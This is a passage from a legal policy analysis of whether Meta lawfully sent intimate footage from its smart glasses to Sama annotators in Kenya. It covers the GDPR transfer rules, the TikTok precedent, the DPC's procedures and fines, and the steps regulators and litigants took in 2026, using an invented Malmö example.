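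Privacy Shield failed because it gave foreigners no remedy, whereas Kenyan law formally offers them one. Anyone whose data a company misuses can complain to the data protection commissioner or seek compensation, and the constitutional right to privacy isn't limited to citizens. Kenyan courts have also ruled against foreign technology companies. In May 2025 the High Court ordered Worldcoin, which had scanned Kenyans' eyes in return for cryptocurrency, to delete their biometric data. But someone in Gothenburg will not bring a case in Nairobi if, unlike the people Worldcoin scanned, they don't know that their data was collected.

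Together, these points would probably support sending pictures that reveal little about anyone. But they leave real doubt about state access to intimate footage, which Meta would have to address with protective measures.

### Why encryption helps so little

Companies usually offer encryption as a safeguard. It works well for a backup, because the foreign company stores a file it cannot open and has nothing useful to give the authorities. An annotator, however, has to see the picture. Meta can encrypt it on its way to Nairobi, but the annotator's computer has to decrypt it before anyone can draw a box around the plant. At that point, anyone who can put pressure on Sama can see it too.

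In its recommendations, the EDPB could not think of a technical measure that would protect the data from the destination's authorities when those authorities have excessive powers and the processor needs the data in readable form. This does not rule out annotation abroad in general, but the result depends on the assessment of the country, since encryption cannot make up for an unfavourable one.

Sending less data is more effective. Besides cropping and masking pictures, Meta could remove the account number and stream the pictures to screens without letting Sama store them. Authorities that seized a computer would then find little of use. Measures inside the office would also help, but The Next Web reported that annotators had no way to flag footage they believed someone had recorded without consent. If so, Sama lacked even a simple way to remove such clips from its screens.

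### The TikTok decision

The closest precedent is the Irish Data Protection Commission's decision of 30 April 2025 against TikTok. Employees in China could remotely access European users' data, which TikTok said it kept on servers elsewhere. TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses, and acknowledged in its own assessment that Chinese laws on counter-espionage, terrorism and intelligence differed materially from European standards. But the commission found that TikTok had not properly assessed the protection of data accessed from China, and had therefore failed to verify, guarantee and demonstrate that this protection was essentially equivalent to that in the EU.

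The commission fined TikTok €530 million, with €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for what it had failed to tell its users. It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it did not comply within six months. TikTok appealed, and the Irish High Court let the transfers continue until it decides the appeal, so the decision is a precedent only to the extent that the court upholds it.

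Two of its points apply to the glasses. Viewing data from abroad counted as a transfer, as it does in the EDPB's guidelines. The exporter also had to prove that the data were protected, so the commission could find a breach without proving that Chinese officials had ever looked at them. If Meta never assessed how well the data would be protected in Kenya, it would be in breach even if no Kenyan official had ever asked Sama for anything.

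Meta would have an easier case on the substance. China has no data protection authority independent of the state, and its intelligence law requires organisations to cooperate with intelligence work. Kenya has a separate regulator, courts that sometimes rule against the government, and a law close enough to the GDPR for the Commission to conclude its talks. A fair assessment of Kenya could be positive, at least for harmless pictures. But Meta's footage includes people undressing at home, which makes its case harder.

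The TikTok case also shows why Meta should search its logs before it assures anyone that no European pictures went to Nairobi. TikTok told the inquiry throughout that it did not store European data in China, then disclosed in April 2025 that it had found some there that February. The commission opened a second inquiry into this in July.

### What wearers were told about the destination

Article 13 requires a company to tell people that it intends to send their data outside the EU, whether an adequacy decision exists and, if not, which safeguards it relies on. It does not explicitly require the company to name the country, but the Irish commission held in the TikTok case that the company must. TikTok's 2021 privacy policy did not name China or explain that staff there could look at data stored in Singapore and the United States. A revised policy of December 2022 did both, and the commission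 accepted it.

Meta's statement that it processes data globally looks much like TikTok's earlier policy. So does its spokesperson's reply to The Telegraph, which WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* reproduces. The spokesperson acknowledged that Meta uses contractors but did not mention a country. A wearer who read the reply would know that someone outside Meta might see a picture, but not that the person might be in Kenya, where a different law applies.

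Meta can defend itself by producing a page from the time that named Kenya, explained the safeguards and was easy for wearers to find from the main policy. If there was no such page and European footage went to Kenya, the breach of Article 13 would be fairly clear, however well Sama protected the footage.

### After Sama

It is not publicly known who took over the labelling when Meta ended Sama's contract in April 2026, or in which country. Nairobi may not have been the only site before then. The Next Web reports that Sama also operated in Uganda and India, and an assessor should ask whether pictures from the glasses went there too.

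A new location mainly changes the transfer question. If the reviewers are now in Ireland or Poland and nobody elsewhere has access, Chapter V no longer applies. In the United Kingdom, which has an adequacy decision, Meta would need no extra safeguards. In India or Ghana, it would need new clauses with the new contractor, a new assessment of local surveillance law and an updated notice to wearers. Meta could also hire its own reviewers abroad. If they worked for the same Meta company that controls the data, there might be no transfer, but the EDPB says that a company must still consider the risks of local law and may have to conclude that it cannot lawfully do the work there.

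The old data may be the more urgent problem. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 9 November that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors. If Sama deleted footage at the end of the contract, the standard clauses required it to certify this to the exporter, and Meta should have that certificate from the spring. If Sama only ever streamed pictures from Meta's servers, there may be nothing left. If it stored any, they could be on computers that a liquidator is about to sell, and Sama, which promised to protect them, will soon not exist. A claim against Sama will be worth little by the time anyone brings one, so a person in the footage would have to rely on Meta.

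### What is unlawful and what is only unproven

Some early reactions claimed more than the evidence showed. Digital Watch wrote that, according to the reports, EU users' data had gone to Sama, but the reporters could not trace a European picture there. Members of the European Parliament were more careful. In *Privacy risks and GDPR compliance issues linked to Meta’s smart glasses*, Dibrani, Fritzon and colleagues (2026) attributed the transfers to the newspapers and asked the Commission how it would ensure that Meta followed the rules on such transfers.

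The answer depends on what is in Meta's files:

| What the files might show | Result under the transfer rules |
|---|---|
| No pictures from people in the EU reached Sama | No breach |
| Pictures reached Sama without clauses or another valid instrument | Unlawful, however carefully Sama handled them |
| Meta and Sama signed clauses, but nobody assessed Kenya | Unlawful, on the reasoning of the TikTok decision |
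| Meta assessed Kenya, but only for pictures of objects | Unlawful at least for intimate footage, since the assessment did not cover it |
| Meta assessed Kenya for intimate footage and limited what annotators could see | Probably lawful as a transfer |

Meta has a large legal department and has already been fined €1.2 billion over data transfers, so it would be surprising if it had signed nothing. The failures in the third and fourth rows are more realistic. A big company might well write its assessment for a general "annotation vendor" before anyone considered that the footage could show bedrooms.

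### The Malmö picture in Nairobi

In the invented example, the picture of the plant and the undressing partner appeared on a reviewer's screen at Sama in January 2026. That was a transfer to Kenya, even if the file never left a server in Sweden. No adequacy decision covered the transfer, and neither the wearer nor the partner had agreed to it. Meta therefore needed standard contractual clauses, or an equivalent, for every link between Dublin and Nairobi.

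Suppose Meta had them, along with an assessment that found Kenyan law good enough for ordinary pictures. The assessor would then ask whether that finding also covered this picture, which showed the partner's body. Cropping the picture to the windowsill would have left almost no personal data to protect in Kenya, and an authority would ask why Meta's assessment had not required it.

If Meta did crop its pictures in this way, and the one from Malmö was sent uncropped because the software failed, Meta could defend the transfer reasonably well. It would still have to show that its notice named Kenya, and that Sama deleted the picture before the liquidators arrived.

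## What data protection authorities have done

As far as is publicly known, no data protection authority had decided by early December 2026 whether Meta could lawfully show footage from its glasses to annotators in Kenya. Authorities had written to Meta, advised the public and taken a pair of glasses apart, and Kenya's regulator had opened an investigation. In the EU, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) would normally make that decision.

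### Why Dublin normally decides

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one authority, the lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. For Meta, that country is Ireland. People can still complain to the authority where they live. If someone in Gothenburg complained about the glasses to the Swedish authority, IMY, it would normally pass the complaint to Dublin, where the case would go through four steps:

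1. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, including those in countries where the processing substantially affects people.
2. Those authorities have four weeks to object, with reasons. If the DPC accepts an objection, it revises the draft and they get two more weeks.
3. If the DPC rejects an objection, the EDPB settles the dispute under Article 65, at first by a two-thirds majority. The result binds the DPC.
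4. The DPC issues the final decision within a month, and Meta can challenge it in the Irish courts.

Other authorities have used this procedure to toughen decisions against Meta. The DPC's draft decision on Facebook's data transfers to the United States proposed suspending the transfers without imposing a fine. Four authorities objected, the EDPB told the DPC to impose a fine, and in May 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion. In the advertising case that ended with fines of €390 million, the DPC was willing to accept contract as Meta's legal basis until the EDPB overruled it.

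But the EDPB can settle such a dispute only once there is a draft decision. If the DPC never opens a formal inquiry, there will be no draft for the other authorities to object to.

The DPC's role also depends on where Meta makes its decisions. Under a 2024 EDPB opinion, a European headquarters counts as the main establishment only if it decides the purposes and means of the processing and has the power to put those decisions into effect. If Meta's company in California alone had decided to train on European pictures, the one-stop-shop would not apply, and every national authority could act against Meta in its own country. Meta therefore has a strong reason to show that its company in Dublin made the decision. It also has a reason not to argue that wearers send their pictures straight to California, even though that argument might help it under the transfer rules.

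### Ways to act without waiting for Dublin

In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 lets any authority concerned take urgent measures in its own country for up to three months. The authority can then ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision.

In July 2023, Norway's authority temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertisements at people in Norway by tracking their behaviour without consent. Meta continued, and the authority fined it a million kroner a day. That October, the EDPB told the DPC to ban the practice throughout the European Economic Area. In 2021, Hamburg's authority had banned Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data, but the EDPB declined to extend that ban because Hamburg had proved neither an infringement nor a need for urgent action.

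Norway was able to rely on earlier decisions that had rejected Meta's legal bases. An authority trying to stop human review of pictures from the glasses would be closer to Hamburg's position in 2021, because nobody has traced a picture from Europe to Nairobi. Meta could also point out that it ended Sama's contract in April, but that would be weak evidence against urgency if another contractor now does the same work. A log entry linking a European account to a reviewer would make an urgent measure much easier to defend.

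National authorities can also act without the lead authority under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which the one-stop-shop does not cover. The directive generally requires a company to get consent before storing information on a user's "terminal equipment" or reading information from it. The *Compendium of G7 data protection and privacy authorities approaches* (2026) states that smart glasses count as such equipment. The French authority, the CNIL, relied on the directive at the end of 2021 to fine Facebook €60 million over cookies.

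The directive would probably not help much with the Nairobi footage. It exempts what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has asked for, which should cover taking a picture to answer a question. Human review happens later, on data that Meta already holds, so the GDPR governs it. The directive is better suited to the persistent identifier that Hamburg's investigators found in the app's diagnostic data than to pictures taken with the glasses.

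### Orders, bans and fines

The DPC can demand Meta's records, carry out audits and enter its premises. If it finds a violation, it can reprimand Meta, order it to erase pictures, suspend transfers, or ban human review temporarily or permanently. It can also fine Meta, and the maximum depends on which rule Meta broke:

| Violation | Maximum share of annual turnover | Maximum for Meta, on 2025 revenue |
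|---|---|---|
| Basic principles, legal basis, special-category data, people's rights or transfers | 4% | $8.04 billion |
| Contracts with processors, security, data protection by design or impact assessments | 2% | $4.02 billion |

Meta's revenue in 2025, its latest full financial year, was $200.97 billion. Four per cent of that is about €7.1 billion at the year's average exchange rate. The calculation uses the whole group's worldwide turnover, even though the controller is the Irish company. The turnover is for the year before the decision, so a fine in 2027 would depend on Meta's 2026 revenue.

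Fines have been far below the maximum. The €1.2 billion fine was about 1.1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year. An authority has to consider how serious the violation was, how many people it affected, how sensitive the data were, and whether the company acted deliberately or negligently. Footage from bedrooms and Meta's earlier violations would raise a fine, while proof that only a few European pictures got past a filter that usually worked would lower it.

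An order could affect Meta more than a fine. The maximum fine is only about two weeks' revenue, whereas an order banning Meta from showing visual queries to reviewers without the wearer's consent would change how it develops the assistant.

### The steps so far

Much of the official activity in 2026 concerns wearers who secretly film other people, which is a different problem from Meta's use of the recordings. The main steps by authorities and private bodies are these:

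| Date | Who acted | Kind of step | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Irish and Italian authorities | Questions | Covert filming |
| March 2026 | Irish and British authorities | Questions | Review in Kenya |
| March 2026 | Kenyan authority | Investigation | AI training and covert filming |
| May and June 2026 | CNIL | Guidance | Covert filming |
| June 2026 | G7 authorities | Guidance | Bystanders, with a mention of human review |
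| August 2026 | HateAid | Criminal complaint | Covert filming |
| September 2026 | Hamburg authority | Technical report | Bystanders and AI training |
| October 2026 | EDPB | Non-binding statement | Bystanders and AI training |
| November 2026 | Dutch authority | Guidance | Camera glasses in general |
| November 2026 | German consumer federation | Lawsuit | Covert filming, advertising and design |
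| November 2026 | Dutch campaign groups | Lawsuit | Sales and AI training |

None of these steps is a binding decision by an authority.

### The first Ray-Ban model in 2021

European authorities had doubts about the glasses from the start. Facebook, as Meta was then called, launched the first Ray-Ban model in Ireland and Italy in September 2021. Italy's authority, the Garante, asked the DPC to question the company about how it would protect the people filmed, especially children, and anonymise their data.

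On 17 September, the Data Protection Commission (2021) published a statement setting out both authorities' concerns. The Commission wrote that people can usually see a phone or camera that is filming them, but the glasses had only "a very small indicator light". Neither authority had seen evidence that Facebook or Ray-Ban had tested the light comprehensively in the field. They called on Facebook to demonstrate that the light worked and to run a public information campaign.

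ITPro's *Irish DPC threatens probe over Facebook’s Ray-Ban smart glasses* described this as an investigation, but the statement only asked for evidence and action, and did not mention human review. The first model took photos and short videos for social media, and Meta added visual queries more than two years later.

It is unclear whether Facebook satisfied the two authorities. Their question was still unresolved five years later, when Hamburg's investigators found the light hard to see outdoors.

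### Letters to Meta after the Swedish investigation

The Irish and British authorities wrote to Meta to ask what safeguards protected the footage, according to *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026), which appeared six days after the Swedish newspapers published their story. Meta replied publicly that contractors review only what users choose to share.

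These letters concern the Nairobi footage more directly than any other European response, but asking for information doesn't commit an authority to further action. No formal DPC inquiry into the glasses is publicly known. The DPC often announces inquiries into large companies, as it did in July 2025 with its second inquiry into TikTok's data transfers to China. The lack of an announcement suggests that it has kept to informal questions about the glasses, though it could have opened an inquiry without announcing it.

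Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could decide sooner. Britain has left the EU, so the ICO does not have to wait for the Irish data protection authority. Its decision would apply only to people in the UK but could force Meta to disclose how the review worked. The result of the ICO's letter is not publicly known.

Some coverage overstated the British step. The Star's *Kenya probes Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses privacy concerns* (2026) repeated a campaign group's description of it as an investigation. The G7 authorities' compendium, published three months later, has a section on their supervisory work but does not mention the letter. The only British project in that section is an augmented reality app that helps people remember tasks and objects around the house. The ICO accepted it into a support programme for innovative products in 2024.

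Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses* reports that IMY, the data protection authority in Sweden, where the story broke, has called for a wider public discussion of whether society is prepared to accept recording devices this discreet. That question is reasonable, but a public debate cannot establish what Meta did with the footage. IMY could do more within the one-stop-shop by asking the DPC to investigate, passing on complaints from Sweden, and objecting if a draft decision is too lenient.

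On 20 April, four days after Sama announced the end of its contract, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Wojciech Wiewiórowski, met Meta in Venice at the company's request. According to the EDPS (2026), Meta presented its investment in AI, including for the glasses, and welcomed the Digital Omnibus. The EDPS does not supervise Meta, so he could not decide anything about the footage at the meeting.

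### Advice to the public

The CNIL warned about smart glasses in May and published an English version of the warning, *Smart glasses* (CNIL, 2026), on 29 June. The warning includes an online survey of a representative sample of 2,128 French adults, 67% of whom said smart glasses pose a risk to people's privacy. Respondents also expressed distrust, unease and worry about consent, deepfakes and what happens to the data. The survey ran from 22 to 29 January, about a month before the Swedish investigation, so the reports from Nairobi cannot explain the distrust.

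The CNIL wrote that recording lights have a limited range and are "even absent for certain uses", a weakness that Hamburg's tests later confirmed. It also reminded wearers that under French criminal law, recording someone in a private place without their consent can be punished by a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

The CNIL advises wearers to tell people nearby that they are using the glasses, switch off functions they no longer need, avoid places where people would not expect a camera, and get people's consent before using pictures of them. Its action plan consists of legal and technical analysis with its European counterparts, talks with other French authorities, and public events. The plan does not include an inspection of Meta.

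The CNIL also made smart glasses a priority for the G7 authorities, because France held the G7 presidency in 2026. Their compendium refers to reports that workers may see nudity, sex and people using the bathroom. It calls them "content regulation workers", which is not quite right, since the annotators in Nairobi were labelling material for AI, not enforcing rules on what people may post. On AI training, the authorities write that a company needs suitable legal grounds to use recordings for a new purpose. They add a reminder from the ICO that the company must also tell users.

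Much of the compendium repeats a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. The Working Party doubted the quality of consent that companies bundle with general terms or require for using a device. It also thought companies should delete raw sensor data as soon as they have extracted what they need. If a user asked the assistant to name a plant, this would mean deleting the picture once the assistant had answered. The opinion makes it hard for Meta to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem, but the authorities have also had twelve years to enforce their own advice.

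The Dutch authority has gone furthest in its advice to consumers. After examining six models, it advised people on 19 November not to buy AI camera glasses for general use yet, according to Soares. It also urged venue owners to ban them through house rules. Shops and customers can ignore this advice, but it may affect sales. The Dutch chain Hans Anders had already stopped selling Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the Netherlands and Belgium in October.

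### Kenya's investigation

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) has taken the clearest formal step by opening an investigation into the glasses. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan digital rights group, petitioned for an investigation on 6 March. The petition relied on sections 8 and 9 of Kenya's Data Protection Act, according to BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC*. More than 150 organisations and individuals supported the call. On 31 March the ODPC confirmed that it had already begun investigating and promised to publish the findings, according to Tongola (2026) in *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses*. No findings are publicly known.

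The ODPC is investigating how Meta processes identifiable information from the glasses, especially to train AI. Mwakilishi's *Kenya Opens Probe Into Meta AI Glasses Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that the ODPC described the investigation as its own initiative, which means it does not have to confine itself to the petition. This could help, because the petition also covered mass surveillance, covert filming and the possible use of Kenyans' data. Covert filming was already a concern in Kenya before the Swedish investigation. In February, reports circulated online that a Russian man had secretly recorded his sexual encounters with women in Kenya and other African countries.

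The ODPC can look for evidence that would be hard for European authorities to get. BAKE names the annotators' employer as Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, a Kenyan company, so the ODPC can question it directly and ask for its labelling instructions and access records. The access records could show whether any tasks involved Swedish accounts.

But the evidence may be disappearing. Sama announced the end of its contract with Meta 16 days after the ODPC confirmed its investigation. It then laid off most of the people who had seen the footage, and it is now winding down. If the ODPC did not secure the records in the spring, it may have to rely on former workers and whatever Meta agrees to hand over.

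The investigation also overlaps with Kenya's adequacy talks with the EU. A finding that a company in Nairobi mishandled Europeans' intimate footage would be awkward for both sides as they complete the deal.

### Questions from the European Parliament

Five days after the Swedish publication, 35 members of the European Parliament, including Dibrani, put a priority question to the European Commission. Most were Social Democrats, but members of the liberal, green and left groups also signed. They asked what the Commission would do, together with national authorities, to ensure Meta followed the rules on consent and transfers, and requested a full assessment of how the planned changes to the GDPR would affect people's privacy. Separately, two Italian members wrote to the DPC, the only authority that could normally open a case against Meta for the whole EU.

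It is unclear what the Commission answered in writing. It has no power to investigate Meta under the GDPR or to tell a national authority what to decide. It can sue a member state that fails to apply EU law, but a lawsuit would be a slow way to get information about the footage in Nairobi.

The Commission's Executive Vice-President, Henna Virkkunen, has since commented on the glasses more generally. At a meeting of EU ministers around the beginning of December, she acknowledged the need for safeguards, according to Soares. She said the benefits for medicine and people with disabilities did not exempt the glasses from EU law, but expressed confidence in the existing rules. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want a coordinated EU position, citing face recognition, weak protection for bystanders and new forms of violence against women.

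A second parliamentary question concerned only covert filming. After reports that men had filmed women in the street to promote seduction coaching, members of the liberal Renew Europe group asked the Commission on 4 June what the EU could do (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026, *Filmed by Meta's glasses without their knowledge*). In September, Paris prosecutors were investigating sexual harassment cases involving smart glasses (Howcroft, 2026, *Paris prosecutors investigate sexual harassment cases involving smart glasses*). These cases depend on what individual wearers did with their cameras, so investigators will probably learn little about Meta's contractors from them.

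### Complaints and lawsuits

Private organisations can also act without waiting for the DPC. In August, the German group HateAid, which supports victims of digital violence, filed a criminal complaint with prosecutors in Frankfurt who specialise in internet crime. The complaint targets the managers of Meta Platforms Technologies Ireland Limited, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retail chains, according to HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026). The Irish company is not the controller named in Meta's privacy policy.

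HateAid relies on a German law, the TDDDG, that bans recording devices disguised as everyday objects if they are particularly suited to recording people unnoticed and intended for that purpose. Violations can lead to up to two years in prison. The glasses look like an everyday object, so the dispute is mainly about whether Meta intends them for secret recording. Germany's Federal Network Agency considers the light recognisable, which supports Meta's side. But in HateAid's own study, 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid has an interest in that result, though the result agrees with Hamburg's findings. The complaint seeks a ban on selling one second-generation model in Germany and does not mention human review or Kenya.

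On 24 November, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) announced legal action over the glasses. *Nutzung von Smart Glasses* (Bergt, 2026) reported the next day that the federation had sued only the company behind Ray-Ban and was still planning its suit against Meta, although the headline of its press release refers to suing both. The federation objects that the companies do not tell buyers about their duties under data protection law. It also criticises Meta's advertising, the design of the glasses and the barely visible light, according to *Smart Glasses* (La Rocco, 2026). Its head, Ramona Pop, said the glasses make it possible to record images and sound "unnoticed" (Jamaica Observer's *Ray-Ban, Meta face legal action over smart glasses’ discreet recording capabilities* (2026)). None of these complaints is about the Nairobi footage.

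The federation could still bring a case about the footage. In 2022, in an earlier dispute between the federation and Meta, the Court of Justice ruled that a consumer association can sue over GDPR violations without a mandate from any particular person. In 2024 it added that these violations include a company's failure to inform people properly about its processing. The federation could therefore sue Meta for not telling wearers that people might review their pictures, without having to find anyone whose picture went to Nairobi.

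A Dutch case deals more directly with Meta's own use of recordings. On 26 November, groups including Offlimits and the consumer organisation Consumentenbond asked a court in Amsterdam to halt sales of the glasses, Soares reports. They also want Meta to change the glasses already in use and to stop training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The ruling is due by 24 December. If the court rules on the AI training, it will have to consider Meta's legal basis. No authority has yet done this for the glasses in a binding decision. The court's order would apply only in the Netherlands, but its reasoning could influence the DPC.

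Lawyers in the American class action over the glasses are also looking for European consumers, according to Politis. That could lead to similar claims in the EU.

### Whether enforcement is too slow

Critics of the DPC say it avoids confronting Meta. In *Ireland’s data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta*, the campaign group Ekō accuses the DPC of using "amicable resolution", a procedure for settling complaints without a decision, to bury a 2024 complaint over direct marketing. A complainant can challenge a decision in court, but has much less to challenge if the authority keeps proposing a settlement. Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties says the DPC is "procedurally evading its responsibility" to investigate Meta. Neither Ekō nor Ryan was talking about the glasses, but their criticism suggests what could happen to individual complaints about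 them.

The DPC's record supports the criticism that it is slow more than the criticism that it is lenient. It took more than four and a half years to decide the complaints about Facebook's and Instagram's advertising. Its first inquiry into TikTok's transfers to China took 43 months, from September 2021 to April 2025. If the DPC opened an inquiry into the glasses in December 2026 and took as long as it did with TikTok, it would decide in July 2030. By then, Meta would have replaced the model, the filter and probably the contractor. But both inquiries ended in fines of hundreds of millions of euros, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the DPC never enforces the law against large companies.

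Companies cause some of the delay. Meta lost a challenge in the Irish High Court to the scope of a DPC investigation that had grown out of a single complaint, according to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026). Meta is entitled to bring such a challenge, and a decision that exceeded the DPC's powers would not survive an appeal. But these cases take up time and staff before the authority has decided anything.

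The Data Protection Commission (DPC) emphasises what it has achieved through supervision, in which its staff question a company and recommend changes without opening a formal inquiry. In its 2025 statement on Meta AI, it said supervision had led several companies to add safeguards before they launched AI products in the EU. In September 2026 it published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which reviews its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. The report covers transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimisation, among other issues, and all four matter for the glasses. In announcing the report, the Data Protection Commission (2026) described its position as a "unique regulatory vantage point", since so many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

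Supervision can protect people sooner than a fine imposed four years later. If the DPC had asked Meta about human review before visual queries reached Sweden in April 2025, Meta might have kept pictures of bedrooms out of the review queue. But outsiders rarely see the DPC's questions or Meta's answers, so they cannot tell whether the DPC missed the risk, accepted Meta's explanation, or is still pressing the company.

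Other authorities describe different limits on what they can do. The CNIL says it cannot deal with the ethical and social issues alone, and Hamburg's authority can criticise the glasses but cannot normally issue an EU-wide order against Meta. The EDPB's October statement offers only preliminary reflections. An EU regulation intended to speed up cross-border cases will apply from April 2027. It will normally give the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases.

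### A complaint about the Malmö picture

Suppose the partner in the invented example somehow learned that a reviewer in Nairobi had seen the picture. The partner could complain to IMY, in Swedish and free of charge. IMY would inform the DPC, which would have three weeks to decide whether to take the case. IMY could ask to handle it as a local matter, since the picture affected only people in Sweden. But the DPC would probably take it, because Meta is likely to use the same review system for wearers in other EU countries.

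If the partner heard nothing within three months, they could go to court to make the authority act. If the DPC rejected the complaint, IMY would formally issue the rejection, so the partner could challenge it in a Swedish court. The partner could also sue Meta in Sweden for compensation, but would need to prove the violation and the harm with much less access to Meta's records than the DPC has.

The DPC might propose an amicable resolution in which Meta deleted the picture and confirmed that Sama had kept no copy. This could be what the partner wanted, and it would be much quicker than a decision. But it would leave the review queue unchanged, and nobody would have ruled on whether Meta was allowed to show the picture to a reviewer.

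In the original example, though, the partner never learns about the picture and so cannot complain. Only an inquiry opened on the DPC's own initiative would help them. The DPC could order Meta to list every picture from a Swedish account that Sama's reviewers opened in January 2026. That list would include the picture from Malmö.
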